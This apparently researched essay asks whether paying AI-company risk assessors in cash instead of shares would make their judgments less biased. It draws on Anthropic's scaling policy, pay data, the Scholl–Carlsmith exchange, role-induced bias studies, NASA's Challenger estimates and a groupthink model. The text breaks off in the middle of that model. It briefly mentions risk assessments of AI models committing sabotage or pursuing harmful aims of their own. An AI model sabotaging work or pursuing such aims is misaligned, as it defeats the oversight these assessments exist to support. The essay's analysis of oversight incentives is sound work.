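# Would taking equity away from the people who judge AI risk make their judgments less biased?

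## Who judges risk at AI companies, and what would count as a less biased judgment

Companies that build advanced AI models assess the dangers of their own models, and they commonly pay the assessors partly in company shares. Those shares may fall if the assessors conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. This is a conflict of interest, because the assessors' private interest could conflict with their duty to judge accurately. One proposed remedy is to pay them in cash. It is unclear how much this would change, since people can also be optimistic about a project because they believe in it, because their careers and friendships depend on it, or because mostly optimists joined in the first place.

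Suppose Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has promised a safety lead 20,000 more shares over the next few years if she stays. Its shares began trading publicly in November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97, a price at which her promised shares would be worth $1.94 million. Employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), but she cannot sell shares she has not yet received. Her team has tested a new model, the results are ambiguous, and she must say whether the company may release it.

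If a "no" lowered the share price by a tenth, she would be about $194,000 poorer on paper. If she lost her job over it, she would lose the whole $1.94 million. Promising her the same sum in cash over the same years would protect her from a fall in the share price, but she would still lose the money if she lost her job, unless the company paid it whether or not she stayed.

### The judges and their pay

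In this report, a risk judge is anyone whose assessment helps decide whether an AI system is safe enough to train, use or release. Many people at Anthropic fit this definition. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

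Safety staff also review each other's work. For a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, Anthropic gave the unredacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. Outside evaluators do some of the judging too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check the draft of its August 2026 Risk Report for omissions. The check took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model owns no shares, but its review began with a disclosure of a conflict of interest because a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

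Technology companies generally pay employees a cash salary plus equity. According to Lessin's *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*, early employees usually get options and later ones get restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $30 and the market price is $97, using the option now gains $67. If the market price drops below $30, using it gains nothing. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, so it keeps some value as long as the share does. Options therefore magnify price movements. A 10% fall from $97 reduces the value of a stock unit by 10% and the gain on that option by about 14%.

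Vesting is the schedule on which these promises become the employee's property. The standard schedule runs for four years with a one-year "cliff", so nothing vests in the first year, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, no longer requires even a six-month wait, according to TechSpot. People who leave normally forfeit whatever has not vested. Equity upside is the gain someone stands to make if their shares or options rise in value. Companies offer it deliberately, and OpenAI's advertisement for a *Compensation Analyst, Equity and Executive Compensation* describes pay programmes that "align our people with OpenAI's long-term success". That alignment does no obvious harm in most jobs, but a risk judge's job includes finding reasons to hold a product back.

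OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no equity and a salary of $76,000. By contrast, each of Anthropic's seven cofounders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds between 231 and 244 million shares, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. At $97 a share, each holding is worth $22 billion to $24 billion. Amodei's salary is $1.4 million, so a one-dollar move in the share price changes his wealth by more than 160 times his annual salary. He also has stock units that vest quarterly for as long as he stays. The cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledges are not legally binding, and people who plan to give shares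 away may still care how much they are worth.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes its trustees as "financially disinterested" in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its share sale. The trustees have the power to elect a majority of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. An unnamed source told Cory Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. Anthropic's policy lets them request an outside review of a Risk Report, but they normally receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

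A judge has a financial stake if they gain or lose money depending on the verdict. Shares are one kind of stake, but an outside evaluator with no shares may still hope for the next contract. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by saying that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, in addition to barring them from holding a financial interest in the company. A disinterested judge, strictly speaking, has no financial stake in the verdict, but may still have other reasons to prefer one answer.

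### Belief, report and decision

The safety lead forms a belief about how dangerous the model is and writes a report. Then she, or more often someone above her, makes a decision. Money can affect the belief, the report and the decision separately, and so can a change in how the company pays her.

Suppose she privately puts the risk of serious harm at 20% but writes 10%, because she expects trouble if she writes more. Only her report is biased, and cash pay might make it franker without changing her belief. Or suppose she sincerely believes the risk is 10%, because she found the worrying test results a little less convincing than she would have at a rival company. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Telling her to be honest would not help, because she already reports what she believes. Cash pay would help only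 if her shares were the reason she wanted a lower estimate.

In another case, she believes the risk is 20%, writes 20%, and the company releases the model anyway. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Paying the experts who draft the report in cash instead of equity would still leave a man with about $22 billion in shares making that decision. The change would still help if an accurate report made a bad decision harder to defend, but a study of what judges believe would not detect that effect on the company's politics.

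A company can also publish a more cautious risk rating without changing the argument behind it. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that Anthropic made the change to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence, and that the company said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anyone using published ratings to measure what staff believed would have recorded a change of mind that may not have happened.

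### What bias means and why it is hard to see

Bias here means a systematic gap between a judgment and what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a probability *q* and the judge says *p*, the bias is the average of *p* − *q* over many cases. Consistently overestimating risk is as much a bias as consistently underestimating it. A judge who is always three points too low is biased, though fairly precise. If a judge is ten points too high on one model and ten points too low on the next, the errors cancel out, so the judge is unreliable but not biased.

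A weather forecaster's bias is easy to estimate by checking whether it rained on about a fifth of the days when she gave a 20% chance of rain. There is no such record for catastrophic risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe per release, but a biased judge says 0.5%. The chance of ten releases without a catastrophe is 82% if the risk is 2% and 95% if it is 0.5%, so ten such releases would favour the biased judge's figure, but only by a factor of about 1.16. It would take nearly 200 releases without a catastrophe to favour that figure by 20 to 1, even though it is the wrong one. A catastrophe would provide stronger evidence sooner, but waiting for one would defeat the purpose of judging the risk.

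There is also no agreed value of *q*. Anthropic's policy concedes that one party's view of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's", and it calls the company's use of outside reviewers an experiment because no established procedures exist. Tests are also giving less guidance. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its "low" rating for automated research, the risk that AI systems take over AI development, but was less confident in it than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score so near the top that the tests no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. Somebody has to judge what the tests leave open, and a preference can influence that judgment.

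As a substitute, researchers can give several judges the same evidence and compare their answers. METR came close to this when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If an outsider with that much access disagrees with the company, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also can't isolate the effect of equity, because the two nearly always differ in more than their shareholdings. Agreement doesn't prove they are right either, because judges from the same professional circle may share a bias.

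An experiment can test whether payment biases judgments even when nobody knows the right answer. A researcher can randomly assign people to two groups, promise one a bonus for a verdict of "safe", pay the other a flat fee, and give both the same file. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the payment caused the difference. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of money, but a laboratory bonus may not affect judgment the way $1.94 million and a career would.

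Judges can also make predictions that resolve sooner than a catastrophe would. For example, the forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that one of its models has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Risk judges with and without equity could forecast a few dozen questions like this, and some of their forecasts could be scored within two years. But the company decides whether to report a crossing, and equity may bias the people who make that decision. A good record of predicting what models will be able to do next year is also only indirect evidence of good judgment about catastrophe.

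### What removing the money would do, in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a neutral reading of the evidence puts the chance that a release leads to serious harm at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Five influences lower the safety lead's odds. Money and identity, her sense of herself as someone who builds AI responsibly, each multiply them by 0.7. Career prospects, her colleagues' opinions and selection each multiply them by 0.8. Selection affects who holds the job, because people who found the project alarming did not apply or have left, while the other four affect the person in it. A factor of 0.7 lowers the odds as much as a mildly reassuring test result would, even though no test was run.

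The judged odds are then

0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.063,

or about 1 to 16, a probability of 5.9%. Take out the factor for money and leave the other four alone, and the odds rise to 0.09, about 1 to 11, or 8.2%. The judgment has improved, and it is still less than half of what the evidence supports.

That calculation assumes that each influence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other influences are. But removing one influence might strengthen another. A judge who has given up her shares may trust her own impartiality more and look less hard for other reasons why she wants the project to succeed. If her identity bias grew stronger as a result, and its factor fell from 0.7 to 0.5, nearly all the gain would be lost. Removing one influence might also weaken the others. Without unvested shares to forfeit, she would lose less money by losing her job, and her colleagues'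 displeasure may be easier to bear. In time the post may also attract people who were never counting on the company's success. If the identity factor rose to 0.8 and the other three factors to 0.9, taking away the shares would reduce bias far more than the money factor alone suggests.

| Situation | Factors still at work | Judged odds | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in shares | money 0.7, identity 0.7, three others 0.8 each | 1 to 16 | 5.9% |
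| Paid in cash, influences add up | identity 0.7, three others 0.8 each | 1 to 11 | 8.2% |
| Paid in cash, influences replace one another | identity 0.5, three others 0.8 each | 1 to 16 | 6.0% |
| Paid in cash, influences reinforce one another | identity 0.8, three others 0.9 each | 1 to 7 | 12.7% |
| What the evidence supports | none | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If the company releases any model whose judged risk is below 10%, it withholds this one only in the reinforcing case. In the additive case, her belief improves by more than two points, but the company still releases the model. If the limit were 7%, the company would withhold it in the additive case too.

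The share of the bias that comes from money also depends on which other influences are present. Removing money while the other four influences stay the same raises the judged risk by 2.3 percentage points. If money were the only influence left, the judged risk would be 14.9%, and removing money would raise it by 5.1 points. So an experiment on people with no attachment to a company could find a sizeable effect of payment, while the same payment could shift the judgment of someone who has worked there for five years by fewer percentage points.

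Other influences may push estimates of risk up. Suppose the true risk is 20%. A judge's professional reputation rests on spotting dangers, which multiplies the odds she gives by 1.4, and her shares multiply them by 0.7. The two effects nearly cancel, so she puts the risk at 19.7%. If she were paid in cash instead of shares, she would put it at 26%.

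## The case for paying risk judges in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that AI companies should pay their risk judges in cash. Scholl pointed out that nearly all staff at these companies hold equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build or release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn of danger stand to lose large sums by doing it. The company could avoid this conflict of interest by paying them in cash. Scholl saw cash pay as a basic precaution, which might be needed even if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

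Scholl meant the remedy for a small group, most obviously company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses). The argument works only if the prospect of losing money changes what these people believe, report or decide.

At Anthropic, the claim about equity is easy to support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the company's final prospectus, which lists 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the $83 offer price, these average about $43.9 million across roughly 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, so many others must have far less than the average. The options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so they now behave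 almost like shares.

### What a warning could cost the judge

Suppose the safety lead with 20,000 promised shares also owns 100,000 shares outright and earns a $400,000 salary. At $97 a share, her 120,000 shares are worth $11.64 million, well below the company average.

Nobody knows how far the share price would fall if the company halted a major release. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). If an indefinite halt cut the share price by 30%, she would lose $3.49 million, or almost nine years' salary.

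Now suppose the company had bought back her 100,000 shares for $9.7 million and replaced the other 20,000 with a promise of $1.94 million in cash, payable over the same years. The fall in the share price would cost her nothing, but losing her job would cost her $2.14 million, made up of the promised cash and perhaps $200,000 in lost salary during a six-month job search. A third kind of contract would pay the promised cash whether or not she stayed.

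| What follows her warning | Loss if she holds shares | Loss if she has cash, forfeited on leaving | Loss if she has guaranteed cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company halts and she keeps her job | $3.49 million | nothing | nothing |
| The company releases the model and she loses her job | $2.14 million | $2.14 million | $0.2 million |
| The company halts and she loses her job | $5.05 million | $2.14 million | $0.2 million |

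How much cash pay helps depends on how likely she thinks each of these outcomes is. If she thinks a warning has a 50% chance of causing a halt and, separately, a 5% chance of leading to the loss of her job, her expected loss is about $1.84 million with shares and $107,000 with forfeitable cash, or 94% less. If she puts the chance of losing her job at 30%, cash reduces her expected loss by 72%. Guaranteeing the cash would remove most of the remaining expected loss.

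The table leaves out her future pay. She may hope for a promotion, a larger award next year or a job at another AI company, and a reputation for blocking releases could hurt her chances of all three. Her salary also depends on the company's survival, but this matters less at Anthropic than at a small startup, because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

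### Which way the share price pushes

Scholl's argument depends on warnings lowering the share price, but the price rose after at least one cautious decision. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. A 7% rise adds about $815,000 to a holding of $11.64 million.

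This is weak evidence about what a real halt would do. Six weeks is a short delay, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also proposed rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating over the weekend and may have affected the price too, and we can't separate these causes using one morning's trading.

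Still, there are other reasons to think that alarm can serve a company. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic's valuation approached $1 trillion while the company was withholding its Mythos model from wide release (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Investors have also heard the general warnings before. Anthropic's share filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so one more employee saying that AI is dangerous would hardly surprise them.

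A specific finding that keeps a product off the market is different. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit income. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. As the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A judge who concluded that a model was too dangerous to help build its successor would threaten that plan.

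So whether shares push a judge toward or against caution probably depends on how long a delay the judge recommends. Suppose a reputation for caution raises the share price by 3%, a six-week delay lowers it by 1%, and a year-long halt lowers it by 30%. The net effect is a 2% gain for the delay and a 27% loss for the halt. A judge with shares would then have a financial reason to recommend a modest delay, even when the evidence supported no delay or a very long one. Scholl's premise looks doubtful for small acts of caution, but much less so for the verdicts that would matter most.

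Shares would also lose value if the company released a model that caused a disaster, and this gives a shareholder some reason for caution. To see how much, suppose that releasing a model adds 10% to the share price if all goes well, and that an accident would cut it by 60%. If *p* is the chance of an accident, release pays on average as long as

10 × (1 − *p*) > 60 × *p*,

which means as long as *p* is below 14.3%. If an accident would make the shares worthless, the limit falls to 9.1%. It can't fall any further, because a shareholder cannot lose more than the whole holding, however many other people the accident harms. If the public would accept a risk of no more than 1%, her shares favour release at every level of risk between 1% and 9.1%, where she ought to say no.

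### Carlsmith accepts the argument and the equity

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also acknowledged that equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

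Scholl asked in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl wrote that someone who evaluates Claude's principles should ideally make sure they won't lose huge sums if their evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe.

Carlsmith granted that equity creates a real conflict of interest, and he thought it could do harm in two ways. Equity can bias what people believe, for instance in safety evaluations. It can also distort their decisions even when their beliefs are sound, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. A safety lead might correctly put the risk at 20% and still prefer a release that makes her richer. Cash pay would remove that motive. Carlsmith thought that refusing equity would "go far" against the conflict, although an employee might also keep quiet to protect a cash salary. He also saw some value in outsiders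 being able to see that a judge did not have this bias, but he was more concerned about the bias itself.

He planned to accept the equity anyway, at least for now. The sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could give some of it away and partly because he valued financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the ability to help his family. He might sell or give up the shares later if his role or his view of the downsides changed. He acknowledged that he would have a conflict of interest in the meantime, even before any shares vested, because he would receive them if he stayed. But if the equity does bias his judgment, it may also bias his later judgment of whether he needs to give it up.

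Another Anthropic employee who holds equity answered Scholl differently, saying that their equity did not affect their decisions much. They were not sure they had ever thought about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought their social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more. They also said that someone strongly motivated by money would be putting more effort into saving tax.

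A commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt the claim. The objection seems right, because an employee would probably report much the same thing whether or not the shares affected them. The point about tax is somewhat better evidence, because it concerns what the employee does. But someone can neglect their tax planning and still dislike the thought of losing several million dollars.

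Someone else in the discussion wondered whether a person whose judgment could be swayed by equity was right for the job. The reply was that people are so limited in their ability to measure AI risk that it will rarely be obvious in a given case that human survival is at stake, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is that ambiguous. This is the best defence of the step that Scholl's original argument left implicit.

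### Who would get cash, and what it would cost

Anthropic could afford to replace its risk judges' equity with cash, even if companies generally pay in equity because they are short of cash. Suppose it has 100 risk judges and each receives $1.5 million of equity a year, the average for OpenAI's employees in 2025. Replacing that equity would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. Doing the same for all 5,300 employees would cost about $8 billion a year, or 6%. Anthropic could probably afford that too, although it also has $637 billion of computing commitments, by Fried's account. It could not buy out the awards that employees already hold, which were worth more than all its cash at the offer price.

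A company without much cash could sell the shares it would have granted and pay its staff with the proceeds, as the blog post *Startup Equity* suggests for startups in general. Anthropic would sell 20,000 shares to investors at $97 each and promise the safety lead the $1.94 million instead of the shares. The number of shares in circulation would be the same, but the investors would carry the risk of a fall in the price instead of her.

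Paying only the risk judges in cash is cheaper, but then the company has to decide who they are. A researcher who joined an evaluation team for six months would have to change contracts twice, which might discourage people from moving. One participant in the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal wanted all technical and policy staff to go without equity, so that more people could look at the evidence without that incentive. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety work would pay much less than making models more capable, and able researchers who care about money would have less reason to choose it.

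Cash of equal value avoids that pay cut on the day of the award, but the two forms of pay can soon differ in value. An employee who took $2.91 in cash instead of a share worth $2.91 would still have $2.91 when colleagues' shares reached $97. A bonus that tracked the share price would compensate her, but it would also give her back the equity upside that cash was supposed to remove. The company therefore has to fix the amount of cash in advance and accept that some risk judges will end up poorer than their colleagues.

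Divestment, or selling shares one already has, deals with past awards, but it can be slow. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. If the safety lead sold all she could of her 100,000 shares, she would still have 55,000, plus the 20,000 she has been promised. If the share price then fell 30% from $97, she would lose $2.18 million, more than five years' salary. She would also need to be careful about what she bought with the proceeds. When Amodei called for restraint in September 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) pointed to a possible effect on chipmakers' shares.

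Some conflicts of interest would remain even if all the equity were sold. In April 2024 Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher married to Anthropic's president, whether he was trying to convert equity into cash. Karnofsky replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of hers. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, whether or not she held equity. Voting rights are now a somewhat weaker reason to keep the shares. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' 50.1% of the general stockholder vote comes from a special share with no economic rights, so it does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep.

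A more ambitious variant, from the same 2024 discussion, is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely and massively improved life. Suppose the safety lead would then receive $10 million, and she thinks a year's delay would raise the chance of that outcome from 80% to 90%. The delay would raise her expected payout by $1 million, whereas it might cost her millions if she held ordinary shares. But somebody would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had gone well, and she would need other income until then. If only her own company's success counted, she would also lose the whole payment by recommending a permanent halt.

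Another participant suggested paying risk judges nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. A reply pointed out that this would exclude competent people without other income. Anyone who lent the judges money in the meantime could also gain influence over them. If the prize rewarded only warnings, the judges would have a financial stake in finding danger.

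## The case that optimism would survive without equity

The Anthropic employee who answered Scholl thought that their social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more than their shares did. If the same is true of most people who judge AI risk, paying them in cash instead of shares would leave most of their bias in place. Money could still have some effect, since the argument requires only that people often become too optimistic about a project without being paid to, and that the causes of their optimism would remain once the shares were gone.

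People without equity might still be optimistic because of the effort they have put into the project, their career reputations, their colleagues' beliefs, or the choice of who joins. Only the first of these causes has good experimental support.

### Identity and invested effort

Drawing on three years of safety work at OpenAI, William Saunders argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* that any decision that risks disaster should involve people without a conflict of interest, and not only people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. But he thought that removing the money would not be enough. In his view, people who have put much time and energy into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, because it is hard to do both at once. If he is right, a safety lead who has spent two years designing a model's safeguards is a poor judge of whether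 they will fail, even if she holds no equity.

This is one former insider's impression. A proper test would assign people to a project at random and ask them about its risks. Debating competitions come fairly close, because the organisers decide by lot who argues for each side. Debaters' beliefs shift toward the side they are given, even when nobody pays them. Psychologists call this role-induced bias.

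Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and filled in a survey just before they spoke. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought Europe's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country, which would have helped the side supporting the motion. They also predicted how well that side would do in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

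The researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement a probability *r* had a chance of winning a cash prize equal to

1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement was true, and 1 − *r*² if it was false.

Someone who answered 70% would have a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Anyone who shaded their answer toward their own side could therefore expect to lose money by it.

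The debaters' answers still leaned toward their own side. The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, but after 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart. Their confidence in the supporting side's chances differed by about 6 points. Neither gap clearly narrowed after they spent an hour listening to each other's arguments. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as it was straight after the debates. Only a third measure, in which debaters divided money between charities, gave a weak result, with no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards.

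A seven-point gap is modest. If one side says 53.5%, the other 46.5% and a neutral person 50%, each side's odds differ from the neutral odds by a factor of about 1.15. The same factor would lower the safety lead's estimate from 20% to about 18%. However, this bias took only 15 minutes to produce, in people who had not chosen their side. Someone who chose her project and has worked on it for years may well be more biased, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

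The researchers also tested whether a larger reward for accuracy would reduce bias, raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some questions. The gap in factual beliefs hardly changed. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error runs from the confidence gap disappearing to it widening slightly, so the experiment does not show that paying for accuracy is useless. The stakes were also tiny, since even with the larger prize a typical debater's bias cost about 2 euros. And rewarding accuracy is different from removing a reward for optimism, which these debaters never had. The experiment shows that bias can arise without such a reward, but not how much bias one would have added.

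Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to a one-sided search for arguments. Debaters could name more arguments for their own side than for the other, and they seem not to have allowed for having searched harder for those. The safety lead can probably list dozens of reasons why her safeguards work, since finding them was her job. More experienced debaters were less biased in their factual beliefs, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 among the less experienced, but their confidence was no less biased.

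Law students show a similar bias. For *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 of them work in groups of three to act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant, and one playing a judge. Half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued for the defendant and two-fifths of the judges. Most of the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference, but only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw the reminder, so it may have helped a little. The bias also may not have affected everyone, since, as Spamann points out, we would see the same 30-point gap if 70% of the students were unbiased.

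In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied a much longer commitment. Students at four law schools had typically spent more than 30 hours on a mock case, and afterwards they overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been given. Practising lawyers also tend to overrate their own cases, but they often choose their clients, so they may have agreed with them from the start. Choice could not explain the students' bias, at least at the three schools that assigned sides effectively at random.

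Although risk judges are supposed to be neutral, the experts who draft a Risk Report at Anthropic have to make the company's argument about its own models, which is somewhat like a debater's task. If the bias comes from arguing a side, the remedy may have nothing to do with pay. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues eliminated a similar bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated.

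### Career reputation

Suppose a risk judge has approved three models and then notices a danger in a fourth that the earlier ones also posed. If she reports it, she reveals that she missed it three times, which may count against her with her next employer. She would have the same motive to doubt the danger even if the company paid her entirely in cash.

The usual example of extreme optimism without equity is NASA, which has no shares for its managers to own. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

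Past experience was on the engineers' side. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought that with great care a mature rocket might fail less than once in 100 flights, but probably not as rarely as once in 1,000. He also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines alone:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
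| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne sold the engines, and its engineers' estimate of the risk of engine failure was about 33 times lower than that of NASA's own engineers. Commercial interest may partly explain the gap. But NASA's managers, who had no equity at stake, gave an estimate ten times lower than Rocketdyne's.

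Feynman also described how officials relaxed their standards. Civil aviation rules treat a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks turned up in many of the shuttle's blades, officials limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at exactly that point. They then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Restoring the stricter rule would have meant admitting that earlier approvals were mistakes.

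That last step is an inference, because Feynman never mentions careers. He suggests that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or that they sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Funding is a financial interest, though the money was the agency's and not the managers' own, and the second explanation involves no motive. The engineers also had careers at NASA, and they were much less optimistic. So NASA is good evidence that people without equity can be wildly optimistic, but only weak evidence that concern for their reputations was the cause.

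The shuttle's software is an exception. A separate group tested it as an adversary of the people who wrote it, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman saw none of the gradual self-deception he had seen with the engines and the rockets. NASA achieved this by changing who checked the work, without changing how anyone was paid.

### What colleagues believe

A judge may also be optimistic because the people around her are. She may trust their judgment, but *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows mathematically that denial can spread even when people learn nothing from one another.

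In his model, members of a group work on a shared project and then all receive the same bad news about it. Each person can accept the news and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. People feel hope or dread about the future, so accepting the news hurts immediately. Explaining it away preserves their hope but keeps them working on a bad project.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens next. Suppose the project had an 80% chance of being good when it started. If everyone works on it, each person gains 10 units if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. A quarter of each person's gain or loss comes from their own work and the rest from their colleagues' work. Working takes 1 unit of effort. Hope or dread is worth 30% of whatever a person expects to gain or lose.

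The bad news arrives, and the safety lead's colleagues accept it. If she accepts it too, everyone stops and she neither gains nor loses. If she explains it away, she expects to gain 10 units, which gives her 3 units of hope. But she loses 1 unit through effort and 2.5 through her own work on a bad project, so she would be 0.5 units better off accepting the news.

Now suppose her colleagues explain the news away and carry on. Their work will cost her 7.5 units whatever she believes. If she accepts the news, she also suffers 2.25 units of dread, for a total loss of 9.75. If she joins them in denial, she loses the full 10 units and spends 1 on effort, but she feels 1.8 units of hope instead of dread, so her total loss is 9.2. (Her hope is lower than before because someone who habitually explains bad news away can't fully trust her own good impression. Her confidence returns only to the original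 80%, which gives an expected gain of 6 units.)

| What her colleagues do | She accepts the bad news | She explains it away |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −0.5 |
| Explain it away and carry on | −9.75 | −9.2 |

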